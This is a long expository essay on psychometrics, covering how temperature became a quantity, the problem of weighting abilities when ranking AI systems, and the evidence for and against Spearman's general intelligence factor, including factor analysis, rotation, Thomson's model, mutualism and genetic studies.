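The paradox is less damaging than it looks, because errors can carry information about real distances. People who judge in fog which of two trees is taller will make more mistakes when the trees are close in height, so the rate of mistakes could tell us something about the difference. On a clear day everyone would get the order right, and we would learn only the order. But we can check the result for trees with a tape measure, and psychologists have no equivalent for ability, so Michell is right that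 the hypothesis needs its own evidence.

### How temperature became a quantity

Scientists used thermometers long before they could show that temperature is a quantity. People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. Thermometers ordered temperatures more consistently, but at first their makers had no common scale. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, quotes the remark.

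Thermometer makers later agreed to mark the points at which water freezes and boils, and to divide the space between them evenly. They had to set these points carefully, since water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Thermometers containing different liquids gave the same readings at both points but different readings in between. According to the NYU notes, when a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which we can't know without a thermometer.

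Jean-André De Luc tried to escape this circle in 1772 by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On his scale, where water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, the mixture should have been at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so mercury looked best. But the calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton, among others, disputed this, and nobody could check it without a reliable thermometer.

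In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made a more modest demand, that thermometers of the same type should agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers did much better: Regnault filled two with air at different densities, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. This was a good reason to prefer air to mercury, and the test required hardly any theory of heat. But it didn't show that air expands evenly, because instruments can agree with one another and all be wrong.

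William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance. An ideal heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of the hot body's temperature to the cold body's as the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat passed on. If the engine takes in 400 joules and passes on 300, the hot body's absolute temperature is 4/3 of the cold body's, for example 400 and 300 kelvins. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but the theory also predicts how gases behave, so physicists could use it to correct real gas thermometers. They can now say that 60 degrees Celsius is about 10 percent hotter than 30, because the two temperatures are about 333 and 303 kelvins.

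This worked because people already roughly agreed on which things were warmer, and because materials respond to heat regularly enough for instruments to agree. Then a theory tied temperature to heat and work, which physicists could measure separately. Physicists also used less accurate instruments to build better ones. Regnault's air thermometer, for example, contained mercury thermometers that measured the temperature of the air in its thin tubes. Early thermometers were useful even before anyone had settled which liquid expands evenly. In the 1760s, Joseph Black used them to study how melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. De Luc's mercury thermometer did more than rank temperatures, though its degrees did not mark exactly equal differences. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* argues that the usual division between ordinal and interval scales is too blunt.

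### Could ability follow the same path?

Larroulet Philippi uses this history to defend psychological measurement as a long-term bet. Researchers can assume that an ability is a quantity, develop measurements and theories based on that assumption, and see whether the measurements and theories fit together better over time.

Michell replies that temperature's success doesn't show that everything with degrees will turn out to be a quantity. He also gives a reason to expect that abilities won't. The knowledge and strategies a pupil needs to move from easy mathematics problems to moderate ones differ in kind from those needed to move from moderate problems to very hard ones. If so, there may be no fact about which of the two steps is bigger.

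Larroulet Philippi answers that this argument proves too much, because if mathematical ability is just a collection of skills, it may be impossible even to rank two pupils who have learned different skills. But many psychometricians use "ability" to mean a hidden property that produces the skills, and such a property could be a quantity even if its effects are varied.

Earthquakes also have varied effects, and seismologists used to grade them by how many people panicked, how much plaster fell and whether the ground cracked. In 1935 Charles Richter defined an earthquake's magnitude by the largest swing it produced on one type of seismometer, after correcting for distance. This definition was testable, because stations at different distances should give the same earthquake the same magnitude. When Richter and Beno Gutenberg extended the scale beyond southern California, they ran into problems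 that eventually led seismologists to better measures.

Larroulet Philippi finds few programmes like this in psychology. One is Lexile, a measure of reading ability, which calculates a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. Researchers can then check whether a reader gets the same score on easy and hard texts. Without such work, he says, the optimists have no good reason for their optimism. General intelligence has no counterpart to Thomson's engine, since no theory specifies what one unit of it would do.

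### One scale for many abilities

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to treating general intelligence as a single quantity for a different reason. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well in some and badly in others. Giving it a single score requires sorting them into types and deciding how much each type counts. They argue that every way of doing this is arbitrary, and that if one model gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will always give a very different result. They therefore reject "linear models", which place all minds on one line from less to more intelligent.

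Suppose we score three systems on language, vision and planning, and combine the scores with two sets of weights:

| | Language | Vision | Planning | Weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 71 | 56 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 50 | 61 | 67 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 40 | 44 | 39.5 |

A comes first if language counts most, and B comes first if vision does. Equal weights give them the same score, 63.3. But equal weights aren't neutral, because the weight an ability gets depends on how finely we divide it. If we split vision into recognising faces, judging distances and spotting movement, and left language whole, vision would count three times as much as language.

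C comes last however we weight the abilities, because A and B both beat it on everything. So the systems have a partial order, in which some pairs have a definite ranking and others don't. A and B aren't equal in the ordinary sense either. If they were, raising A's language score from 90 to 91 would put A ahead. But people who cared most about vision would still prefer B, because it would still have the higher vision score.

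A partial order is enough to support some claims, such as the claim that A and B are both more capable than C. But it ranks fewer pairs of systems as the list of tasks grows. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, one of two systems would beat the other on every task a quarter of the time with three tasks, but only once in 512 times with ten. Even people don't beat dogs at everything, since dogs are far better at following a scent.

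We can choose the weights to suit a purpose. A translation agency has good reason to choose A, and a company that inspects bridges from photographs has good reason to choose B. But then the score measures suitability for a particular job, and another employer can reasonably use a score with different weights.

The best reply to the weighting argument comes from statistics. In *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938), Samuel Wilks showed that when many positively correlated tests are combined, almost any two sets of positive weights produce nearly the same overall scores. Every weighting includes what the tests have in common, and the rest tends to average out. Malcolm Ree, Thomas Carretta and James Earles illustrated the result in *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) and concluded that the rank order stays almost constant.

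We can check this for the weights in the table. Suppose we test a large population, all the tests have the same spread, and every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*. If *w* and *v* are two sets of weights that each add up to 1, the correlation between the two overall scores is

(*r* + (1 − *r*)Σ*wv*) / √[(*r* + (1 − *r*)Σ*w*²)(*r* + (1 − *r*)Σ*v*²)]

Here Σ*wv* is 0.29, and Σ*w*² and Σ*v*² are both 0.38. The two overall scores correlate at 0.76 if the tests are uncorrelated, at 0.93 if *r* is 0.5, and at 0.98 if *r* is 0.8. When the tests are positively correlated, using more of them also raises the correlation between the overall scores. Suppose there are twenty tests, and one examiner counts the first ten three times as heavily as the last ten, while another does the opposite. Their overall scores correlate at 0.98 if *r* is 0.5, but at only 0.60 if the tests are uncorrelated.

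Two individuals with very different strengths can still swap places, as A and B do. Extreme weights also matter, because if one examiner counts only language and another only vision, their scores agree no better than the two tests do. Wilks's result applies to a given set of tests, so we can't use it to choose which tests to include. It also takes the scores on each test as given, so it can't turn an order into amounts.

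Still, the result shows that arbitrary weights alone don't rule out a useful ranking. How much the weights matter depends on how much the minds we compare differ in their profiles, which we have to test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly accept this, since they say a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. The positive manifold counts against Gardner's view, though how strongly depends on the size of the correlations.

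## The general factor in human test scores

Wilks's result applies only to tests that correlate positively. Spearman published the first good evidence that mental tests do so in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). At a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow, he collected exam ranks in four subjects and corrected them for age. He also obtained a ranking for music, and used a single-stringed instrument to find the smallest difference in pitch that each boy could hear. For the 22 boys who took music lessons, the correlations were:

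| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, even the one between Classics and telling two notes apart. Spearman was also struck that they never rise along a row or down a column, with one exception. Maths correlates slightly more with music than with pitch. He concluded that all six activities draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", with Classics drawing on it most and music least, and that each activity also needs something of its own.

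Spearman's sample of twenty-two boys was small, and some of his other conclusions were rash. At a village school, he estimated the correlation between what different signs of intelligence have in common and what the senses have in common. One estimate, corrected for measurement error, was 1.01, which is impossible for a correlation. He averaged it with other estimates, got 1, and concluded that the two were the same thing. Few psychologists would now agree, but the positive correlations have held up very well.

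### How factor analysis works

Suppose we put every test on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Spearman's theory then says that a person's score on any test is

score = (loading × *g*) + specific part

A person has the same *g* on every test. The specific parts, which include luck, are unrelated to *g* and to one another. The loading is the correlation between the test and *g*. If two tests have nothing in common except *g*, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Here are four invented tests, with their loadings in brackets:

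| | Vocabulary (0.8) | Arithmetic (0.7) | Puzzles (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (0.7) | 0.56 | | |
| Puzzles (0.6) | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Memory (0.5) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Researchers start with the correlations and work back to the loadings. For vocabulary, we can multiply its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then divide by the correlation between those two, which gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The other loadings cancel out, leaving the square of vocabulary's loading, 0.8. Real correlations never fit this exactly, so researchers use a computer to find the loadings whose products come closest to all of them.

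Spearman later used a check on whether one factor is enough. We split the four tests into two pairs, multiply the two correlations, and do the same for the other ways of pairing them:

0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

Each product contains all four loadings once, so the three products must be equal if the theory is right. Psychologists call this the tetrad check. Most tables of positive correlations would fail it, so it is a real test. For Spearman's four school subjects, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are nearly equal for such a small group.

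Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in people's scores on that test that *g* accounts for. In the example, the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent, an average of 43.5 percent.

Real results can look much like this. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* analysed four short tests from a large British health study. The loadings ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 in size, and the general factor accounted for 40 percent of the variance. A simpler method, which finds the weighted total that captures the most variance, gave 55 percent for the same tests. That total includes some variance specific to each test, so percentages from different methods aren't directly comparable.

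### How general the finding is

John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test scores from the twentieth century. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that the tests correlated positively in every study, and that a general component accounted for around 40 percent of the differences in people's performance, sometimes more. Some of the original researchers had said they found no general factor.

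The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, collected 97 samples with 52,340 people. Factor analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several correlated factors, which a second round of analysis reduced to one. The first factor explained 45.9 percent of the variance on average. However, as *The Psychologist* points out, the general factor need not be the same in every dataset.

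Shalizi has argued that psychologists get positive correlations because they choose tests that correlate. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post that defends *g*, answers with tests whose designers rejected *g*. The makers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery thought *g* was a statistical artefact and set out to measure nine separate broad abilities. All the correlations among its 29 tests were still positive, from 0.05 to 0.73, and most of the tests were more closely related to *g* than to the ability they were meant to measure.

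This is a good answer, though psychologists still decide what counts as a mental test. Jensen's definition leaves out abilities that depend much on sharp senses, strength or dexterity, and the blog post dismisses Howard Gardner's "bodily-kinesthetic intelligence" because it has little intellectual content. So the finding covers a very wide range of tasks, but not everything people do well or badly. It also applies to whole tests. Jensen estimates that single questions picked at random from a varied pool correlate at only about 0.10, and the general pattern becomes prominent when we add many questions together.

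*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) tested whether different batteries yield the same *g*. If they did not, there would be no single general factor. The study compared three batteries that different groups had developed, with 42 tests in all. The 436 adults who took them were mostly twins raised apart and their relatives and spouses. The *g* factors from the three batteries correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. This goes beyond Wilks's result, which concerns different weights for the same tests, because the three batteries used different tests.

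*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations between *g* factors were all at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77. The Cattell test consists of four very similar kinds of pattern puzzle, and a battery needs a variety of tasks to give the usual *g*.

These correlations are between factors in a statistical model, which removes the effects of luck and of whatever is specific to each test. The overall scores people actually receive on different IQ tests correlate less strongly, typically at around 0.8 according to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*

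### What the scores predict

People mostly keep their rank relative to others when they retake cognitive tests. *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit et al., 2024) combined 205 studies that tested the same people more than once. For 20-year-olds who took a test again five years later, the correlation between the two scores averaged 0.76. Scores are much less stable in preschool children. Over a much longer interval, Deary and colleagues report correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between intelligence scores at age 11 and at about 80.

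The scores also predict how children do at school. *The Relative Importance of Intelligence and Motivation as Predictors of School Achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) pooled 74 studies with about 80,000 participants and found that achievement correlated at 0.44 with intelligence and 0.27 with motivation. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.44 means that a pupil in the top half on the intelligence test has about a 65 percent chance of being in the top half at school. Kaufman et al. (2012) found a closer link between general factors, with an average correlation of 0.83 between the *g* of a set of ability tests and the *g* of a set of school achievement tests, partly because the two kinds of test are rather alike.

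Estimates of how well general mental ability predicts job performance have fallen. For years psychologists quoted a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reduced the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.22. With a correlation of 0.51, someone in the top half on the test has a 67 percent chance of being in the top half at work, compared with 57 percent at 0.22.

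Much of the disagreement is about how far to correct the correlation between test scores and job performance. Employers can measure performance only for the people they hired, whose scores vary less than those of the applicants. This narrower range lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. Before any adjustment, the correlation in the 2023 analysis was 0.16.

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, blame most studies' reliance on supervisors' ratings to measure performance. In older data that Hunter had pooled, mental ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests of the work. This is a fair objection, though a hands-on test shows what people can do when someone is watching, and employers also care what they do day to day.

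Work may also have changed. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, examined 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep decline in their size, even before corrections. They attribute the decline to education. When employers require a degree, applicants for a given job are more alike in ability, so a test has smaller differences to detect.

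Deary and colleagues estimate that people who score one standard deviation higher on intelligence tests in youth have a 20 to 25 percent lower risk of death and many illnesses over the following decades.

So *g* is more than skill at taking a particular test. But a number can predict well without standing for any one thing. A credit score predicts who will default on a loan, though it is only a weighted total of facts about a person's borrowing.

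### Why one factor was not enough

Spearman's original theory held that different tests share nothing except *g*, which is a stronger claim than that they correlate. The theory fails when a battery includes several tests of the same kind. Suppose that two verbal tests, vocabulary and reading, correlate at 0.52, that two spatial tests, paper folding and block patterns, also correlate at 0.52, and that each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.20. The tetrad products are 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27 and 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. No single set of loadings on *g* can produce both.

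Spearman had seen a mild case of this in 1904. He compared two Latin exams with two French ones and estimated that about a quarter of what each pair had in common was not shared with the other pair. He thought such overlap occurred only between very similar activities, but larger batteries showed that it was much more common. Even with the four UK Biobank tests, the model fitted well enough only after researchers added an extra link between two reasoning tests.

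In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities instead of one general factor, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and spatial visualisation. But people who were good at one of these also tended to be good at the others, and Thurstone later accepted that there might be a general factor as well.

Most psychologists now use a hierarchy of this kind. In Carroll's 1993 version, narrow abilities such as memory span are at the bottom. Narrow abilities that correlate especially closely form broad abilities in the middle, and *g* is at the top because the broad abilities correlate too. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model combines Carroll's hierarchy with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had separated fluid ability, which is for solving unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which depends on what a person has learned. Horn never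 accepted the *g* at the top. Hendrycks's team took its ten domains for scoring AI from the combined model.

Test scores reflect broad abilities as well as *g*. Average vocabulary and general knowledge hold up well into old age, while speed and abstract reasoning decline from young or middle adulthood, so one overall score would hide the difference. When Johnson and colleagues tried a model with *g* but no broad abilities, it fitted their three batteries much worse. They estimated that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability and warned against treating the rest as noise.

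The general factor therefore survived in a weaker role. The *g* at the top of a hierarchy explains only some of the correlations between different tests, whereas Spearman's *g* was supposed to explain all of them.

### Reification and rotation

The best-known attack on *g* is Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Gould, a palaeontologist, accused intelligence researchers of reification. He argued that they had calculated a summary of some correlations, named it, and then treated it as a real thing in people's heads.

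Deary and colleagues say that Gould was wrong to call *g* a necessary result of the statistical method. If all the correlations between tests are positive, a general factor must appear, but the method doesn't make them positive. If ten tests didn't correlate at all, the best weighted total would capture only 10 percent of the variance.

Gould's argument from rotation is harder to answer. When a battery needs more than one factor, there are many equally good ways to choose them. Here are two for the verbal and spatial tests above:

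| | General | Verbal minus spatial | Verbal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Paper folding | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Block patterns | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

One description uses the first two columns of loadings, and the other uses the last two. To predict a correlation, we multiply the two tests' loadings on each factor and add the products. For vocabulary and reading, the first description gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the second gives 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.52. For vocabulary and paper folding, both give 0.20. The two descriptions fit the data equally well, but only the first includes a general factor.

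The name "rotation" comes from picturing the tests as points on a map and the factors as its axes, which we can turn without moving the points. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition*, compares *g* with lines of longitude, which are useful for locating places but aren't physical features of the Earth.

Jensen replied that rotation only hides *g*, and he called any method that hides a general factor when one exists "simply wrong". The verbal and spatial factors in the table are uncorrelated because we required them to be, so each has a small loading of 0.14 on tests of the other kind. What the four tests have in common is still there, spread across these loadings. If we instead require each factor to involve only its own kind of test, the two factors have to correlate at 0.38, and a general factor reappears above them.

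He was right that no choice of axes can remove the overlap. People who are good with words would still tend to be good at folding paper. But "when one exists" assumes what Gould and Turkheimer dispute. Turkheimer imagines two unrelated abilities, with every test drawing on both. The tests would then all correlate positively. If two such abilities had produced our table, with the loadings in the last two columns, Jensen's preferred method would still produce a general factor.

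So the charge of reification is fair against anyone who infers a common cause from factor analysis alone. It does not count against *g* as a summary or rule out a common cause. Deciding whether there is one requires other evidence.

### Whose *g* is it?

Even if everybody agreed on the factors, the test scores would not determine each person's exact *g*. In the example with four loadings, a person has four scores, but the theory explains them with *g* and a specific part for each test, which makes five unknowns. A high vocabulary score could come from a high *g* or from a particular gift for words, and the other three scores only make some combinations more likely than others. The best estimate from all four scores correlates with *g* at 0.89. On the IQ scale, about a third of people would have a *g* more than 7 points away from their estimate.

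This differs from ordinary imprecision because we can construct two sets of *g* values for the whole population that both fit the theory perfectly but correlate with each other at only 0.57. Some people would be above average in one set and below average in the other, and we could not tell from the scores which set was right, even if we tested more people. The statistician Edwin Wilson raised this problem with Spearman's theory in 1928, and it is now called factor indeterminacy.

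Adding tests narrows the range of values that fit. With forty tests, ten at each of our four loadings, any two sets of values that fit would correlate at 0.95 or more. But this assumes that one factor explains all the correlations among the forty, and real batteries of that size need several. In practice, a long and varied battery places people on *g* fairly well, but quite different sets of values can fit the scores from a short one.

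The factor also depends on who takes the tests. Suppose we give our four tests to students who have all passed the same entrance exam. Among them, the standard deviation of *g* is half that in the general population, while the specific parts vary as much as before. The vocabulary test's loading then falls from 0.8 to 0.55, and the share of variance that *g* accounts for, averaged over the four tests, falls from 43.5 percent to 17.5 percent, even though no student's abilities have changed.

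When psychologists say that *g* accounts for 64 percent of the variance in vocabulary, they are describing how the members of a group differ. They don't mean that 64 percent of the words Eva knows came from *g*. Eva's own *g* is only her position relative to the others in that group.

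## Whether one cause lies behind the human general factor

Eva's position on *g* might only summarise how well she does on many tests, or it might reflect a real property that helps to produce all her scores. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If we carry a set of thermometers from room to room, their readings rise and fall together because the temperature of the room is their common cause. An economic index also rises when most companies do well, but it only summarises their performance and doesn't cause it.

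If *g* is a common cause, anything that raised it would improve every kind of mental performance, but if it is a summary of mental abilities, it can be raised only by improving some of them.

Correlations between tests can't by themselves show whether the general factor has a single cause. Kovacs and Conway (2016) give an example in *Process Overlap Theory*. If John knows more words than most people, he is probably also better than most at picturing a shape from another angle, but this doesn't show that he used the same general intelligence on both tests.

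### Many separate elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that positive correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, so that being strong in one says nothing about being strong in another. Each test draws at random on half of them, and a person's score is the total strength of those 500. Two tests will then have about 250 elements in common. If all the elements vary equally from person to person, the correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number that each test uses:

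250 / 500 = 0.5

So every pair of tests correlates at about 0.5, although hardly any of the elements are general. In a battery of ten tests, only about one of the 1,000 elements would contribute to all ten.

Tests can also use different shares of the pool. If one uses a share *p* and another a share *q*, they correlate at √*p* × √*q*. Spearman's theory gives the same formula, with the tests' loadings in place of the square roots. A pool could therefore produce the earlier table of four invented tests if vocabulary used 64 percent of the elements, arithmetic 49, puzzles 36 and memory 25. The table would still pass Spearman's tetrad check. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn concluded in a 2009 paper, quoted by Kovacs and Conway, that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two" theories.

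In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model. The simulation had eleven tests, as many as a widely used IQ battery, and 2,766 independent abilities. Each test used a random selection from a shared pool of 500 abilities, plus others that no other test used. Shalizi gave 1,000 simulated people random strengths in all the abilities and added up their scores. Factor analysis produced a single factor that accounted for 47.8 percent of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and a standard check showed no need for a second factor. Yet only three abilities contributed to all eleven tests. The factor was larger in this run than the average over a thousand runs, which was 29 percent of the variance.

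Shalizi concluded that *g* is a myth in a limited sense. We can calculate *g*, and it accounts for a lot of the variance in test scores, but this shows only that the tests correlate. Shalizi thinks factor analysis is no evidence of a common cause, even if one exists. Shalizi does not offer Thomson's model as a serious account of thought. The model makes *g* look too strong, because real test batteries need more than one factor.

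Shalizi had written that nobody had made a case for *g* except through invalid arguments from factor analysis. In *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blogger who uses the name Dalliard replied that Jensen filled most of a book of nearly 700 pages with other evidence, including genetics and brain physiology. This is a fair correction, but much of the evidence is consistent with *g* being either a common cause or only a summary. For example, Dalliard points out that *g* is heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for some of the differences between people. As Shalizi had noted, the sum of a person's height and blood fat is also heritable, even though it is meaningless. Dalliard also cites a study in which *g* at age 11 accounted for 59 percent of the variance in maths exam results about five years later, and 18 percent in art and design. But the total of many separate elements would also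 predict exam results if the exams drew on the same elements.

Dalliard argues more convincingly that even if Thomson's theory is true, *g* is still a dimension on which people differ, just as height is real even though it is the combined length of many bones. In the example with 1,000 elements, a test that uses half of them correlates at 0.71 with the total strength of all 1,000, and 0.71 is also its loading on *g*. So *g* would be that total. This answers the claim that *g* doesn't exist, but it gives up the idea that *g* is a common cause of test scores. Height is likewise not a common cause of bone lengths, although growth hormone is.

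Jensen, whom Dalliard quotes, had more direct objections to Thomson. Repeating a string of digits forwards must use many of the same elements as repeating it backwards. Yet these two tasks correlate less closely than vocabulary does with copying patterns with blocks. A defender of Thomson can say that vocabulary and block copying must share more elements than they seem to, but the same reply would work for any pair of tests, so the theory predicts very little. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that Jensen's findings are robust. Even if they are right, the theory will be hard to test until someone says what the elements are.

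### One property of the brain

Jensen traced *g* to the brain's speed, and the psychologist Hans Eysenck traced it to how efficiently nerves transmit signals. Jensen compared the brain's abilities to two electric motors that run off the same battery. As the battery runs down, both motors slow at the same rate, although they have no parts in common. On this view, *g* is a common cause of different abilities but is not itself an ability. John would handle words and shapes with different parts of his brain, and both parts would work well because of some quality they share.

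No brain property measured so far comes close to accounting for *g*. The condition of the white matter, which carries signals between brain regions, explains only about 10 percent of the variance in *g*, according to Kovacs and Conway. They also report that very simple laboratory tasks correlate with IQ, but always below 0.30. The psychologist Douglas Detterman found that each of these tasks correlates with *g*, but they don't correlate with one another. If they all reflected a single underlying speed, they should.

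Another candidate is a network of brain regions. In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory, which traces differences in *g* to fourteen areas, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, and the connections between them. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, notes that people with the same IQ can differ in brain size, cortical thickness and patterns of brain activity. If people can reach the same *g* with different strengths, the network is less like Jensen's battery than a set of parts whose combined strength matters.

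### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006 Han van der Maas and other colleagues proposed a theory called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate but help one another grow. A child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

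Here xᵢ is the current level of one ability, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it gets. With two abilities and a link of 0.2 in each direction, this means:

- vocabulary = its own limit + 0.2 × reasoning
- reasoning = its own limit + 0.2 × vocabulary

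Suppose vocabulary and reasoning help each other develop, so that each ends up at its own limit plus 0.2 times the other's final level. A child whose limits are 10 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning then reaches 11.7 and 8.3. Even if the two limits are unrelated and vary equally among children, the final levels correlate at (2 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.38. With ten abilities, weaker links of 0.07 are enough to give every pair a correlation of 0.42. In this model, no ability is general, and *g* is a by-product of abilities helping each other develop as a child grows up.

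Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal links predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. A good fit to one round of scores therefore doesn't show whether the measured abilities share a hidden factor or influence one another directly, as in the network models that *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* describes. To find out, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly and see whether strength in one ability comes before growth in another.

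Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, tested 227 children aged six to eight in three rounds. Vocabulary and reasoning each helped to predict growth in the other, as they had in a 2017 study. In a simulation where a rival model was true, data of this size and kind almost always favoured that model. The study is direct evidence for mutualism, but it covers only two abilities over a short part of childhood. The researchers did not assign some children to learn more words, so something else, such as good teaching, may have driven growth in both abilities.

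Gignac objects that *g* is stable from about age three, whereas mutualism seems to predict that the correlations build up through childhood. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan reply that the objection rests on a false premise.

### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory keeps Thomson's idea that tests overlap, and specifies which mental processes they share. The theory says that mental tests draw on executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, block distractions and direct attention. The tests also draw on processes for particular material, such as words or shapes. All kinds of test correlate because they share executive processes, and verbal tests correlate especially closely with each other because they share verbal processes as well.

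According to the theory, strong verbal processes can't make up for weak executive ones. A person must meet both demands of a question to get it right, so the chance of success is the two chances multiplied together. If someone has a 20 percent chance of meeting the executive demands of a word puzzle, raising their chance of meeting its verbal demands from 50 to 90 percent lifts their chance of solving it only from 10 to 18 percent. For someone with a 95 percent chance of meeting the executive demands, the same verbal improvement lifts it from 48 to 86 percent. Differences in other skills therefore affect scores less when executive processes are weak, which could explain why tests tend to correlate more strongly in groups with lower scores.

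John Duncan and colleagues demonstrated one kind of executive failure in their experiments. People watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one, switching streams or staying according to a sign. Some ignored the sign, even though they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test made this mistake, and hardly anyone who scored above average did.

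Process overlap theory attributes the general factor to several causes instead of one. Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe IQ as an index of specific abilities and say that a general factor creates an "illusion of explanation". In support of their theory, working-memory tasks, which depend heavily on executive processes, correlate with IQ at up to 0.80. But executive processes are fairly general. If they worked as a single system, the theory would be hard to distinguish from one with a common cause.

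### A general factor in the genes

De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, analysed seven tests from UK Biobank, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. They estimated genetic correlations, which measure how far the genetic differences associated with scores on one test are also associated with scores on another. These averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for correlations between the scores themselves. A general genetic factor accounted for an average of 58.4 percent of the genetic variance, a figure that excludes differences in scores that arise for other reasons.

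The factor accounted for 95 percent of the genetic variance in a test of joining numbers and letters in alternating order, but only 9 percent in reaction time. This counts against the theory that tests correlate because they all depend on plain speed, although the figure was 69 percent for a timed task of matching symbols to digits. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* used twelve tests and found that a single genetic factor fitted poorly, scoring 0.71 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Three correlated factors scored 0.96. So Spearman's idea that one factor is enough fits the genetic data poorly, as it did the test scores.

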